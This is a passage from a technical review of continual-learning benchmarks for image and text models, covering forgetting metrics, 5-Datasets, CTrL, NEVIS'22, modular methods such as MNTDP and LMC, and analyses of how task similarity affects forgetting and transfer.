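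They also introduced a score that adjusts for differences between the datasets:

$$\rho = \frac{A - A_{\text{guess}}}{A_{\text{joint}} - A_{\text{guess}}} - 1$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy on a dataset after later training, $A_{\text{guess}}$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $A_{\text{joint}}$ is the accuracy of a network trained jointly on all the datasets so far. A network scores 0 if it matches joint training and −1 if it does no better than guessing. For example, on a 100-class task where joint training reaches 53% and guessing gives 1%, a network with 27% accuracy scores −0.5. On a ten-class task where joint training reaches 99% and guessing gives 10%, a network needs 54.5% accuracy for the same score.

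Serrà and colleagues call this the forgetting ratio, but it also drops when a network never learned a task well. Progressive neural networks cannot forget, because they add new weights for every task and freeze the old ones, yet they scored −0.11 after eight datasets.

For comparison, Serrà and colleagues ran the same methods on ten tasks made by splitting CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Five tasks have two CIFAR-10 classes each and the other five have 20 CIFAR-100 classes each, so every task has 10,000 images.

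| Average forgetting ratio at the end | Eight datasets | Ten CIFAR tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | −0.80 | −0.70 |
| Ordinary training | −0.66 | −0.30 |
| Ordinary training, only the last layer after task 1 | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| PathNet | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Progressive neural networks | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Hard attention to the task (HAT) | −0.06 | −0.09 |

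HAT, the new method, learns which units of the network to switch on for each task, then blocks changes to the weights those units need. It came first on both streams. Ordinary training lost more than twice as much on the eight datasets as on the CIFAR tasks, even though the CIFAR stream is longer. Elastic weight consolidation ranked behind PathNet and progressive networks on the eight datasets but ahead of them on CIFAR. However, PathNet's results varied a great deal between runs, and the CIFAR gap between elastic weight consolidation and progressive networks is smaller than the variation between runs.

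Learning without forgetting did worse than ordinary training on both streams, so the variety of the datasets can't be the main cause. In *A continual learning survey*, the same method reached 41.9% on ten tasks cut from Tiny ImageNet, against 21.3% for plain fine-tuning. The two papers used different networks and chose the methods' settings differently. Serrà and colleagues searched for settings on a single random order, and note that another method, less-forgetting learning, was so sensitive that good settings for one order were bad for another.

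### Five small datasets in a row

The collection now known as 5-Datasets is easier to run because its images are small. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates* (2020) took it from a 2018 experiment by Ritter and colleagues. The model trained on MNIST, notMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, in that order, with 20 passes over each dataset and a separate output head for each.

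*Adversarial Continual Learning* (2020) used five random task orders instead of one. Its method, ACL, splits the network into a shared part and a small private part for each task. Training changes the shared features until a second network can't predict the task from them, so that the shared part keeps only knowledge common to all tasks. ACL used no pretraining and stored no old images for either stream below.

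| | 5-Datasets: accuracy | 5-Datasets: backward transfer | Split CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks: accuracy | Split CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 27.3% | −42.1 | 34.7% | −48.6 |
| Best rival (UCB; HAT) | 76.3% | −1.3 | 77.0% | 0.0 |
| ACL | 78.6% | 0.0 | 78.1% | 0.0 |

UCB changes weights less when the network is more certain about them. On 5-Datasets, ACL was compared only with UCB and plain fine-tuning. The paper gives no joint-training score for this stream, so there is no upper bound to compare with. On Split CIFAR-100, joint training reached 78.7% with an ordinary network and 79.9% with ACL's design.

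Fine-tuning averaged only 27.3% accuracy on 5-Datasets because it forgot almost everything it had learned from the earlier datasets. If it ended at 80% on the last dataset, it averaged only 14% on the other four, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. But some of the gap to ACL exists because fine-tuning learned the datasets less well in the first place. Even with all the accuracy lost to forgetting added back, it would reach at most 69%.

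Researchers still use 5-Datasets to supplement split benchmarks. *Increasing Depth of Neural Networks for Life-long Learning* (2022) added it to Split CIFAR-100 and two other splits because its data change more between tasks. *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?* (2026) pairs it, for the same reason, with ten-task splits of CIFAR-100 and of a dataset of 200 bird species.

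### What else changes between the datasets

When a network forgets more on a stream of different datasets than on a split benchmark, the greater variety of images may not be the only cause, because several other things change at the same time.

The datasets differ in size, so a network that makes the same number of passes over each makes many more weight updates on a large one and has more opportunity to overwrite old knowledge. The size of a dataset can also vary between papers. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning* describes all five of its datasets, including notMNIST, as having about 50,000 training images, while Serrà and colleagues' version of notMNIST has 16,853. Some researchers value imbalance between tasks as realistic. *A continual learning survey* used tasks of equal size from Tiny ImageNet for its main experiments and added two highly unbalanced streams to represent a real-world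 setting.

Resolution and preparation differ as well. *Increasing Depth of Neural Networks for Life-long Learning* enlarged the 28-pixel MNIST images to 64 pixels and made no other changes to them, but it randomly cropped and flipped the images of its split benchmarks during training. A difference in results between the two kinds of stream could therefore come partly from the preparation. Some resizing is hard to avoid, but researchers can train a separate network on each resized dataset to show what accuracy is possible after resizing.

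Difficulty varies even more. Serrà and colleagues' network reached 99.5% on MNIST alone and 52.7% on CIFAR-100 alone. When they compressed these single-task networks with HAT, 1.2% of the weights remained for MNIST and 21.4% for CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by 0.1 and 3.6 points. *Compression-aware Continual Learning using Singular Value Decomposition* (2020) similarly found that CIFAR-10 took up the most memory of the five datasets and MNIST the least. The forgetting ratio and the decathlon score both adjust for difficulty when they compare accuracies, but a hard dataset may still use up capacity in the network that later ones need.

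Averaging over random orders partly solves this problem, because easy and hard datasets then both appear at every position. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) found that order is a significant source of variation and that papers rarely state the exact order. A researcher with small networks could run all 120 possible orders of five datasets, but eight datasets have 40,320.

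Many of these experiments also start with ImageNet, which gives an advantage to methods that freeze or protect the first network. Aljundi and colleagues measured how closely related each new dataset was to the earlier ones, and ImageNet was the closest match for all six of their main datasets. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos froze different starting networks and adapted each to the same group of datasets. Mean accuracy was 86.5% when they started from ImageNet, 83.7% from sketches, 79.9% from Caltech-256 (a smaller photograph collection) and 76.3% from random weights. On the two datasets of drawn images, Omniglot and sketches, starting from sketches worked better than starting from ImageNet. Starting from ImageNet is reasonable for testing a system that will begin with a large general model, but the results may not hold for a learner that begins with a dataset of flowers.

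Finally, a collection depends on its builder's choice of datasets. Rebuffi and colleagues call their ten domains representative without describing how they selected them. Three of the five datasets in 5-Datasets show digits or letters, so it is less varied than its name suggests. Well-known datasets do have published results to compare with, and later sequences for models trained on images and captions reuse many of them. To limit the builder's influence, NEVIS'22 draws its 106 tasks from three decades of computer-vision papers.

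Tasks cut from a single dataset can also differ sharply from one another. *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models* (2026) classifies its streams by how sharply the data change. It counts Split CIFAR-100 as mild and two streams from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark as abrupt. It also classifies a stream cut entirely from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, as abrupt.

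## How can a benchmark show transfer between tasks?

A learner that has trained on ten kinds of photographs may need fewer examples to learn an eleventh. To measure this forward transfer, researchers usually compare the learner with a model trained on the new task alone. They get one number per task, but can't tell from it which earlier task helped or whether another interfered. To find out, they need a stream of tasks in which some earlier tasks should help with a later one and others should not.

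### Why a random split says little about transfer

A random split of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes has no such contrast. The dataset's superclasses give a rough idea of how related two tasks are. Across the dataset, 200 pairs of classes share a superclass, such as maple and oak. For any two tasks, about four of these pairs on average have one class in each task. Some tasks are slightly more related than others by chance, but no earlier task is clearly the right one to build on, and none is irrelevant.

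In *NEVIS'22*, Bornschein, Galashov and colleagues (2022) cut ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes and compared several ways of choosing the starting weights for each new task. One method copies the network from the previous task, and another copies the past network whose features best classify the new images. On the ImageNet tasks, copying the latest network worked best, and the differences between methods shrank sharply as the computing budget grew. On their own stream of 106 tasks from many different datasets, copying the latest network did clearly worse than choosing a related one. Being good at recognising useful past tasks therefore gives a method no advantage on a split benchmark.

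The amount of data matters too, because a task with plenty of examples leaves little for earlier tasks to add. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning*, call the room for improvement *headroom*:

$$\text{headroom}_t(N) = S_t(N_{\max}) - S_t(N)$$

Here $S_t(N)$ is the accuracy on task $t$ after training on $N$ of its own examples, and $N_{\max}$ is ten times the usual number. On a common suite of 15 text tasks, ten times more data improved a small language model by only two points on average. None of 14 ways of reusing weights from earlier tasks, each tried with the best source task, did noticeably better than plain training. There was more room for improvement on a task with only ten examples, where mixing in well-chosen examples from earlier tasks added 6.6 points, about as much as ten more examples of the task itself.

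Random splits can show that one method transfers better than another on average. Chen and colleagues used Split CIFAR-100 to do this. *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning* (2025) also uses ten-task splits of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet to test whether measures of a sequence's transferability correlate with the accuracy methods reach on it. But a random split can't isolate the effect of relatedness, because the experimenter hasn't varied how related the tasks are.

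### Five short streams that end in a test

*Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) introduces CTrL (Continual Transfer Learning), a benchmark that deliberately varies how related its tasks are. It has five short streams of tasks and one long one, all built from small image datasets. Every task in the short streams has ten classes, and the learner receives the task identity in both training and testing. Tasks without a number in this table have 400 training images each.

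| Stream | Tasks in order | What a good learner should do on the last task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | CIFAR-10 (4,000 images), MNIST, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 (400) | Reuse the first task and score about as well as it did there |
| Knowledge update | CIFAR-10 (400), MNIST, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 (4,000) | Learn from the new images as well as a fresh network would |
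| Changed inputs | MNIST digits on a coloured background (4,000), CIFAR-10, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, the same digits on another colour (50) | Relearn the early layers and reuse the later ones |
| Changed outputs | CIFAR-10 (4,000), MNIST, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels (400) | Keep the features and learn a new output head |
| Plasticity | MNIST, textures, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 (4,000) | Ignore the earlier tasks and match a fresh network |

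Shuffling the labels means that "horse" might be class 3 in the first task and class 5 in the last. Plasticity is the ability to keep learning new things.

Veniat and colleagues measure transfer as the learner's accuracy on the last task minus that of the same network trained on that task alone. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reaches 72% accuracy with 4,000 images and 36% with 400. The learner can therefore gain up to 36 points on the last task of the direct-transfer stream, and the first task contains what it needs to gain all of them.

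Their own method, MNTDP, builds a network for each task from seven modules, which are blocks of layers stacked in order. When a new task arrives, it finds the past network whose features best classify the new images. It then trains seven candidates. The first replaces only that network's output layer, the second replaces the top two modules, and so on up to an entirely new network. MNTDP keeps the candidate with the best validation accuracy. Because it never changes old modules, it can't forget earlier tasks.

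| Gain on the last task (percentage points) | Direct transfer | Knowledge update | Changed inputs | Changed outputs | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy of a fresh network* | *36%* | *71%* | *60%* | *37%* | *71%* |
| Ordinary training | +1 | −13 | −3 | −1 | −14 |
| Freezing all but the output head | +35 | −28 | −21 | +33 | −42 |
| Freezing all but the first layer | +29 | −34 | +35 | −12 | −44 |
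| Elastic weight consolidation, online version | +33 | −31 | +27 | +29 | −43 |
| Replay | 0 | −24 | 0 | +13 | −20 |
| Progressive neural networks | +29 | −17 | +10 | +25 | −15 |
| MNTDP | +36 | +1 | +2 | +33 | −1 |

No fixed strategy does well on every stream. Freezing all but the head works when the old features suit the last task, but loses 42 points when they don't. Freezing all but the first layer does best when the inputs change but fails when the outputs change, because the frozen head still predicts the old labels. Elastic weight consolidation gains about 30 points on three streams and loses 31 and 43 on the other two. Its average gain is three points, and a random split would show only this kind of average.

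MNTDP comes close to the ideal result on four streams. It fails on the stream with changed inputs because none of its candidates replaces the first module and keeps the rest. The method also needs to choose the right past task. When Veniat and colleagues had it build on a random one, it ended up sharing no modules, and its transfer score fell by about 20 points on the direct transfer stream and 30 on the stream with changed outputs.

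Forgetting can destroy transfer under ordinary training. In the first task of the direct-transfer stream, the network reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10. After four unrelated tasks, it trained on 400 new images of the same classes and scored 37%, one point more than a fresh network. This seems to conflict with Inamdar and colleagues, who found that a handful of examples restores performance on old tasks. They tested after ten training steps, while Veniat and colleagues trained until validation accuracy stopped improving. Meng and colleagues found that a head start from old weights fades over a long training run, which may explain part of the difference. The unrelated tasks in CTrL also come from other datasets, so they may have caused more forgetting than further classes of the same dataset would.

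The short streams test little between two extremes, in which the last task repeats the first or has nothing in common with the others. One distractor in the changed-inputs stream, SVHN, also shows digits, so it isn't strictly unrelated to the last task. In the knowledge-update stream, the transfer score doesn't measure whether performance on the first task improves. MNTDP stays at 37% on that task even after reaching 72% on the same classes with ten times as many images. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs for these streams, so differences of a few points mean little.

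### Do standard benchmarks separate methods?

Veniat and colleagues argue that commonly used benchmarks don't distinguish well between methods and that CTrL does. Readers can check this in the paper's results, which include the same methods run on Permuted MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks each.

| Final average accuracy (%) | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | CTrL, mean of five short streams | CTrL, 100 tasks |
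|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 49 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Freezing all but the output head | 89 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, online version | 95 | 54 | 43 | 27 |
| Replay | 90 | 66 | 44 | – |
| Separate networks | 98 | 82 | 58 | 57 |
| Progressive neural networks | 98 | 78 | 57 | – |
| MNTDP, cheaper version | 97 | 75 | 59 | 68 |
| MNTDP | 98 | 83 | 64 | 75 |

This claim does not hold in general. Scores on Split CIFAR-100 range from 18% to 83%, a wider spread than on the short CTrL streams. The spread would probably be even wider if elastic weight consolidation hadn't had an advantage. The researchers chose its penalty strength by running the whole stream several times, but chose the settings for most other methods task by task.

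The claim holds better for the methods in the last four rows, which can give each task new weights and so neither forget nor run out of capacity. They all score 97% or 98% on Permuted MNIST, but their scores differ by eight points on Split CIFAR-100 and by seven on the short CTrL streams. Average accuracy on CTrL separates them no better than Split CIFAR-100 does, because it includes four or five tasks that can benefit little from earlier ones.

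The gain on the last task distinguishes the methods. Progressive networks lose 17 points on knowledge update and 15 on plasticity, while MNTDP loses at most one. On Split CIFAR-100, MNTDP shared no modules and beat separate networks by one point. Veniat and colleagues attribute this to the tasks being fairly distinct and having plenty of data. Split CIFAR-100 can therefore distinguish methods that forget from methods that don't, but it did not lead MNTDP to reuse modules.

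### A hundred tasks from a few datasets

CTrL's long stream mixes tasks from the same dataset, as in a split benchmark, with tasks from different datasets, as in an aggregated one. For each of the 100 tasks, Veniat and colleagues pick a dataset at random and then five of its classes at random. In the sequence they publish, tasks 19 and 20 use the same five MNIST digits in a different order, while in task 8 the learner must tell apart spiders, maples, tulips, leopards and lizards.

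Large tasks have up to 5,000 training images and small ones have 25, or five per class. Half of the first 33 tasks are small, as are three quarters of the next 33 and all of the last 34. A learner can therefore do well on the late tasks only by using what it learned from earlier ones.

MNTDP reached 75%, 18 points more than separate networks, and used less than half their memory (102 MB against 244 MB). The fixed-size networks did much worse. Elastic weight consolidation scored 27%, and a version of HAT widened to fill the graphics card's memory scored 32%. These are averages over three random versions of the stream, with standard errors of about one point or less. The long stream shows that reuse helps when data are scarce. Its average doesn't show what kind of earlier task a method drew on, and the short streams are better for that.

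### Transfer without task identity

MNTDP needs task identity to find the right modules at test time. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement with a method called LMC, which attaches a small network to each module to score how closely an input resembles the data that the module trained on. Each layer mixes the outputs of its modules according to these scores, and LMC chooses the output head in the same way. If an input doesn't resemble the training data of any module in a layer, LMC adds a new module to that layer.

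| Final average accuracy (%) | Task identity at test | Direct transfer | Knowledge update | Changed inputs | Changed outputs | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | yes | 62.7 | 63.2 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 63.9 |
| MNTDP | yes | 66.3 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| MNTDP, choosing its most confident path | no | 41.9 | 43.2 | 32.7 | 37.9 | 35.1 |
| Replay with one shared head | no | 60.4 | 65.3 | 58.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |
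| LMC | no | 67.2 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 55.1 | 63.5 |

LMC without task identity roughly matched MNTDP with task identity on four of the five streams, while MNTDP lost 19 to 35 points without it. The exception was the changed-outputs stream, where LMC recognised the images from the last task but sent them to the first task's head, which numbers the same classes differently. A horse is class 3 in one task and class 5 in the other, so no method can label horses correctly in both without being told the task. Of CTrL's short streams, this one makes sense only in the task-incremental condition.

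Replay with one shared head scored best on knowledge update. It treats the first and last tasks as the same ten classes, so training on the 4,000 later images also improves the first task, and its backward transfer was +6 points. MNTDP can't improve the first task this way because it freezes that task's modules and returns to them at test time. LMC also freezes old modules, but when it isn't given the task identity, it can send first-task images to the modules and output head trained on the larger last task. Its backward transfer was +2.3 points.

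Ostapenko and colleagues also ran the long stream and a 30-task version of it, and let LMC use task identity only to choose the output head. MNTDP reached 64.6% after 30 tasks and 68.9% after 100, against 62.4% and 63.9% for LMC. LMC used 32 modules for the 100 tasks and MNTDP used 142, but adding modules didn't help LMC, as one run with 98 reached only about 61%. Picking the right modules from the input alone seems to get harder as their number grows.

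MNTDP scored 68.9% here and 75% in the original paper. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning*, Valkov, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) got 65.6% for MNTDP on the 100-task stream and 69.7% for their own method, PICLE. Separate networks scored 55.0% in the same comparison, so MNTDP led them by about 11 points, compared with 18 in the original paper. The papers used different networks, so a reader should compare methods only within one paper.

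Valkov and colleagues also extended CTrL with a suite called BELL, which tests whether a learner can combine skills from different tasks. Each task asks a yes-or-no question about two images, such as whether both show a number below 5, so a network has to recognise what is in the images and then apply a rule. In one stream, the last task has only a few examples and combines the image source of one earlier task with the rule of another. On this task, PICLE gained 46 points over a network trained from scratch. MNTDP gained only 11, because it can reuse modules from just one past network at a time. This difference can't show up in CTrL's original streams, where a single earlier task always contains everything useful.

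### Sampling tasks from thirty years of papers

In CTrL, the researchers decide which datasets to use and which to repeat. Bornschein and colleagues wanted a stream that didn't depend on such choices. They collected papers from the main computer-vision conferences and from medical workshops, and drew 90 at random for each year from 1989 to 2021 (fewer if there weren't enough). They then listed the tasks in each paper's experiments. They kept a task if it was, or could be turned into, a classification task, its data were public, and the licence allowed research.

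NEVIS'22 is a stream of 106 tasks with about 8 million images, in order of publication. It omits repeats of a dataset within ten years, so ImageNet appears twice, once from a 2011 paper and once from a 2021 paper. The tasks include recognising objects, textures, faces and printed text, as well as counting people in crowds and reading X-rays. The largest datasets have more than a thousand times as many images as the smallest.

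This variety provides the contrast that a random split lacks. For a subset of the tasks, Bornschein and colleagues trained a network on one task, fine-tuned it on a later one and compared the result with training from scratch. Training first on ImageNet or the scene dataset SUN397 helped with most later tasks. Almost any earlier task improved results on Stanford Cars, but none improved results on the crowd-counting dataset Mall. Some combinations gave worse results than training from scratch.

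### Counting computation in the score

The learner may use the 79 tasks from the first 27 years for development. Its score is its average error on the 27 tasks from the last three years, which it may go through only once. Bornschein and colleagues report this error together with the number of arithmetic operations the learner used over the whole stream, including the search for settings such as the learning rate. A learner that transfers well should need less computation for each new task. Counting the search also prevents a method from looking better merely because it tried more settings. With 16 settings per task, a single point on their graphs took 1,696 training runs.

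The learner may keep all old data and networks, with no limit on memory, because Bornschein and colleagues consider storage cheap compared with computation.

| Method | How it trains the network for a new task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Starts from random weights | Highest error |
| Bayesian search | Starts from random weights and picks each new setting from the results so far | Lower error, but for more computation |
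| Fine-tuning from the latest task | Starts from the previous task's network | Clearly worse than choosing a related task |
| Fine-tuning from a related task | Starts from the past network whose features best classify the new images | About five points less error than separate networks |
| Multi-task training | Starts from a related task's network and also trains on data from related tasks | About the same error as fine-tuning at the highest budget, for more computation |

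Fine-tuning from a related task worked well even in chains of more than ten steps, where each network started from the one before it. Starting from a network pretrained on very large outside collections reduced the error further.

Nine datasets appear twice in the stream, so they test transfer much as CTrL's direct-transfer test does. Bornschein and colleagues compared the learning curves from the first and second encounters, using Wołczyk and colleagues' normalised measure of learning speed. Fine-tuning from a related task scored close to the maximum of 1 on MNIST and the Olivetti faces. Fine-tuning from the latest task scored lower on average, and on a dataset of 15 kinds of scenes the model learned more slowly the second time.

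No method got better at transfer as the stream went on. The advantage over separate networks grew steadily but didn't accelerate, even though later tasks could draw on far more earlier ones. On the last nine datasets, mostly chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, no method gained much over separate networks, although these datasets are closely related.

### Many small datasets, little gain

Bornschein and colleagues removed some of the 79 development tasks and reran fine-tuning from a related task to find out which earlier tasks mattered.

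| Development tasks | Number | Average error on the last 27 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 27.6 |
| All except ImageNet | 78 | 30.3 |
| Only datasets with at least 10,000 training images | 40 | 27.0 |
| A random 40 | 40 | 28.2 |
| Without the first 30 | 49 | 29.5 |
| Without the last 30 | 49 | 28.3 |
| Without a random 30 | 49 | 28.3 |

Removing ImageNet raised the error by 2.7 points. Removing 39 small datasets lowered it by 0.6, which is no more than the variation between random selections of 40 tasks, so the small datasets contributed nothing measurable. Removing the first 30 tasks raised the error more than removing 30 others, because the first 30 include ImageNet and several other datasets that many later networks started from.

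The finding applies to these methods, not to small datasets in general. Fine-tuning starts each new network from a single past network, so it cannot directly combine information from 39 small datasets. Multi-task training can combine data from several tasks, but its gains did not justify the extra computation.

Transfer also depended on the size of the new dataset, and helped most at intermediate sizes. On datasets with more than 100,000 images, separate networks were competitive, as one would expect. The methods also gained little on datasets with fewer than 1,000 images, where there should be plenty of room for improvement. By contrast, MNTDP did well with 25 images per task on CTrL's long stream, probably because that stream often returns to the same few datasets.

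### What sampling from papers cures

Random sampling prevents researchers from picking datasets that suit their method or that they already know. Anyone can check the procedure behind NEVIS'22, which was not possible with the Visual Decathlon. NEVIS'22 still depends on some choices, such as the list of conferences and the ten-year rule. Bornschein and colleagues also shrink all images to 64 by 64 pixels in their experiments, which they acknowledge is a poor fit for tasks that depend on fine detail, such as counting crowds.

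The stream is also limited to classification, so it can't show, for example, whether learning to classify objects helps a network locate them. Its tasks come in a single order, the historical one. Bornschein and colleagues shuffled the whole stream three times and fine-tuned each network from the latest task. The average error was 25.3%, against 26.0% when they shuffled tasks only within each year. The error fell whenever a large dataset such as ImageNet came earlier. Korte and colleagues point out that two studies with the same tasks in different orders test two different learners, because the network has a different training history when it reaches each task. A result on NEVIS'22 therefore describes only one possible order, in which ImageNet arrives in 2011.

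Forgetting barely affects scores in NEVIS'22. The baselines keep a separate network for every task, and the protocol records the error on each task right after training. A learner that forgot every earlier task would score worse only if forgetting made later tasks harder to learn or increased the compute needed to learn them.

### Later work on the same questions

Studies from 2025 and 2026 apply ideas from both benchmarks to other tasks. Meng and colleagues measured how training a language model on each of eight text tasks affects its learning of the others. As in NEVIS'22, some combinations help and others do harm. Their method therefore replays examples mainly from the earlier tasks that it predicts will help with the new one.

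*Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a reference value for forward transfer in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. The experimenter trains a separate model from scratch on each earlier task, fine-tunes each one on the new task, and takes the best result. A continual learner should do at least as well as that result. The comparison shows whether the learner found the most useful earlier task, but it requires a separate experiment for every pair of tasks. It would add little on a random split, because the best earlier task would be hardly better than the rest.

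*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* follows the same plan as CTrL's short streams, and its last task combines earlier skills, as in BELL. Its scores run from 0 for failure to 100 for a hand-written program that solves the task.

*SAFE-Merge* (2026), which tests ways of merging networks trained on different tasks, is closer to NEVIS'22 in its variety. It uses streams of 8, 14 and 20 image datasets, including satellite photographs, tissue samples and facial expressions, and averages over ten random orders of each stream so that the results don't depend on a single order. But it reports only average accuracy and backward transfer, and neither measures whether an early dataset made a later one easier to learn.

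## Do less similar tasks cause more forgetting?

In several studies that varied task similarity on its own, forgetting depended on what the tasks shared, and making tasks less alike sometimes reduced it. Researchers often expect a stream of different datasets to cause more forgetting than a split benchmark, because its tasks have less in common. Some results seem to support this. In Serrà and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training caused more than twice as much forgetting on eight datasets as on ten CIFAR tasks. But those datasets also differed in size and difficulty, and Permuted MNIST is one of the easier benchmarks even though its tasks share almost nothing.

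### A network with two features

Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and its answer is $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$. To keep the arithmetic simple, the features stay fixed and training changes only the two weights. Each of the two tasks has one example. The first task's example has features (1, 0) and the correct answer 1, so training sets the weights to (1, 0).

Suppose the second example has features (0, 1). Training then changes only $w_2$, so the network still answers 1 on the first task, whatever the second task's correct answer is. If the second example instead has features (1, 0) and the correct answer −1, training has to move $w_1$ from 1 to −1, so the network answers −1 on the first task too.

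If the second example has features (0.6, 0.8), it partly overlaps with the first. The network initially outputs 0.6 on it, so if the correct answer is −1, the output has to fall by 1.6. Gradient descent moves the weights along the example's features, so they change by −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and end at (0.04, −1.28). The network now outputs 0.04 on the first task.

If $c$ is the overlap between the two examples' features (0, 1 and 0.6 in these cases) and $t$ is the second task's correct answer, the answer on the first task ends at $1 + c(t-c)$. Its squared error is

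$$c^2(t-c)^2$$

| Overlap | Second task's answer is also 1 | Second task's answer is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First task's answer 1, error 0 | First task's answer 1, error 0 |
| 0.6 | 1.24, error 0.06 | 0.04, error 0.92 |
| 1 | 1, error 0 | −1, error 4 |

When the two tasks require the same answer, the error is zero if their features overlap completely or not at all, and largest at an overlap of 0.5. When they require opposite answers, the error keeps growing with the overlap. A new task interferes most when it uses the same features but requires a different answer, and tasks that use separate features don't interfere.

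### When animals and vehicles look alike to a network

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for this pattern in ordinary image classifiers. To find where in the network forgetting occurs, they first split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and trained three kinds of convolutional network on them, with one head per task. The layers near the input hardly changed during the second task. When they reset the layers near the output to their state after the first task, accuracy on that task rose significantly, and much more than when they reset the layers near the input.

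They then trained a network to tell two objects apart, such as a ship and a truck, and afterwards to tell apart either two other objects or two animals. The network forgot less when the second task was also about objects. In another experiment, the first task had four classes, two animals and two objects, and the second had two more objects. The network forgot the object classes more than the animal classes, so similarity reduced forgetting in the first experiment and increased it in the second.

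Ramasesh and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network learned first. Training only on ships and trucks doesn't push a network to represent animals with different features, so a cat activates many of the features it uses for ships and trucks. After a first task with both animals and objects, the network represents the two groups differently, and training on new objects changes the animal features little. To test this explanation, the researchers added a third class, "other", to a two-class first task and filled it with images from the remaining CIFAR-10 classes. The network then learned to represent unfamiliar images differently, and it forgot less.

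They formalise the idea by treating the features as fixed after the first task, as in the two-feature example. One step of training on the second task changes the network's scores $f$ on an old image $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x'} \Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}$$

where the sum runs over the new images $x'$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the loss. $\Theta(x,x')$ is the overlap between the features of the old and the new image. If all the overlaps are zero, the old scores can't change. If the second task simply repeats the first, the overlaps are large, but the extra training doesn't cause forgetting because it pushes towards the same answers.

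To vary how similar the two tasks were, Ramasesh and colleagues blended each image from the new task with one from the old task, blended the labels in the same proportion, and varied that proportion. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. One weakness of the experiment is that when the blend is mostly old images, the second task works like replay, which would reduce forgetting regardless of how similar the tasks are.

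In a test on CIFAR-100, a network learned six superclasses, and then the researchers replaced the animals in two of them, medium and small mammals, while keeping the labels the same. Of the four unchanged superclasses, large carnivores (bears and leopards) lost the most accuracy. The other three were electrical devices, food containers and vehicles.

### Similarity as a number

Photographs come with no measure of how similar two tasks are, but in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) the experimenter sets the similarity. As in Korte and colleagues' experiment on task boundaries, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's outputs. Here there are two teachers, one per task, and the student has a separate head for each task. The inputs are random numbers drawn in the same way for both tasks, so the tasks differ only in the rule that turns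 inputs into answers.

In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, enough to learn both tasks. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two teachers' input weights, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Forgetting was worst at intermediate similarity. Lee and colleagues suggest that with unrelated teachers the student can use a separate hidden unit for each, and that partial similarity makes this separation harder.

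Similarity also affected transfer, and the effect reversed during training. Just after the switch, students with similar teachers improved faster on the second task. Later, they got stuck at a moderate error, while students with nearly unrelated teachers kept improving. A student starting from random weights would have learned the second task without trouble, so training on the first task had given the stuck students a bad starting point.

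Lee and colleagues then separated two kinds of similarity. Tasks have high feature similarity if they need to detect similar things in the input, and high readout similarity if they turn those features into answers in similar ways. Sorting MNIST digits into odd and even, and then into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, needs the same features but different readouts. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs different features but could use the same readout.

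When they varied both kinds of similarity in larger networks, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate level of one kind if the other was held fixed. The results also depended on when forgetting was measured. The maximum forgetting during training was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the tasks were identical, because relearning the same task causes a temporary loss that later disappears. Two papers that measure forgetting at different times could therefore rank the same pairs of tasks differently.

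### Same inputs, different answers

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, derived exact formulas for a simpler, linear network with one set of weights for both tasks. Each example starts from a few hidden numbers. One random matrix turns them into the input and another turns them into the correct output. The correlation $\rho_a$ between the two tasks' input matrices is their feature similarity, and the correlation $\rho_b$ between their output matrices is their readout similarity. When there are far fewer hidden numbers than inputs, the average results are

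$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b - \rho_a)$$

$$\text{retention} = 1 - \rho_a^2(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1)$$

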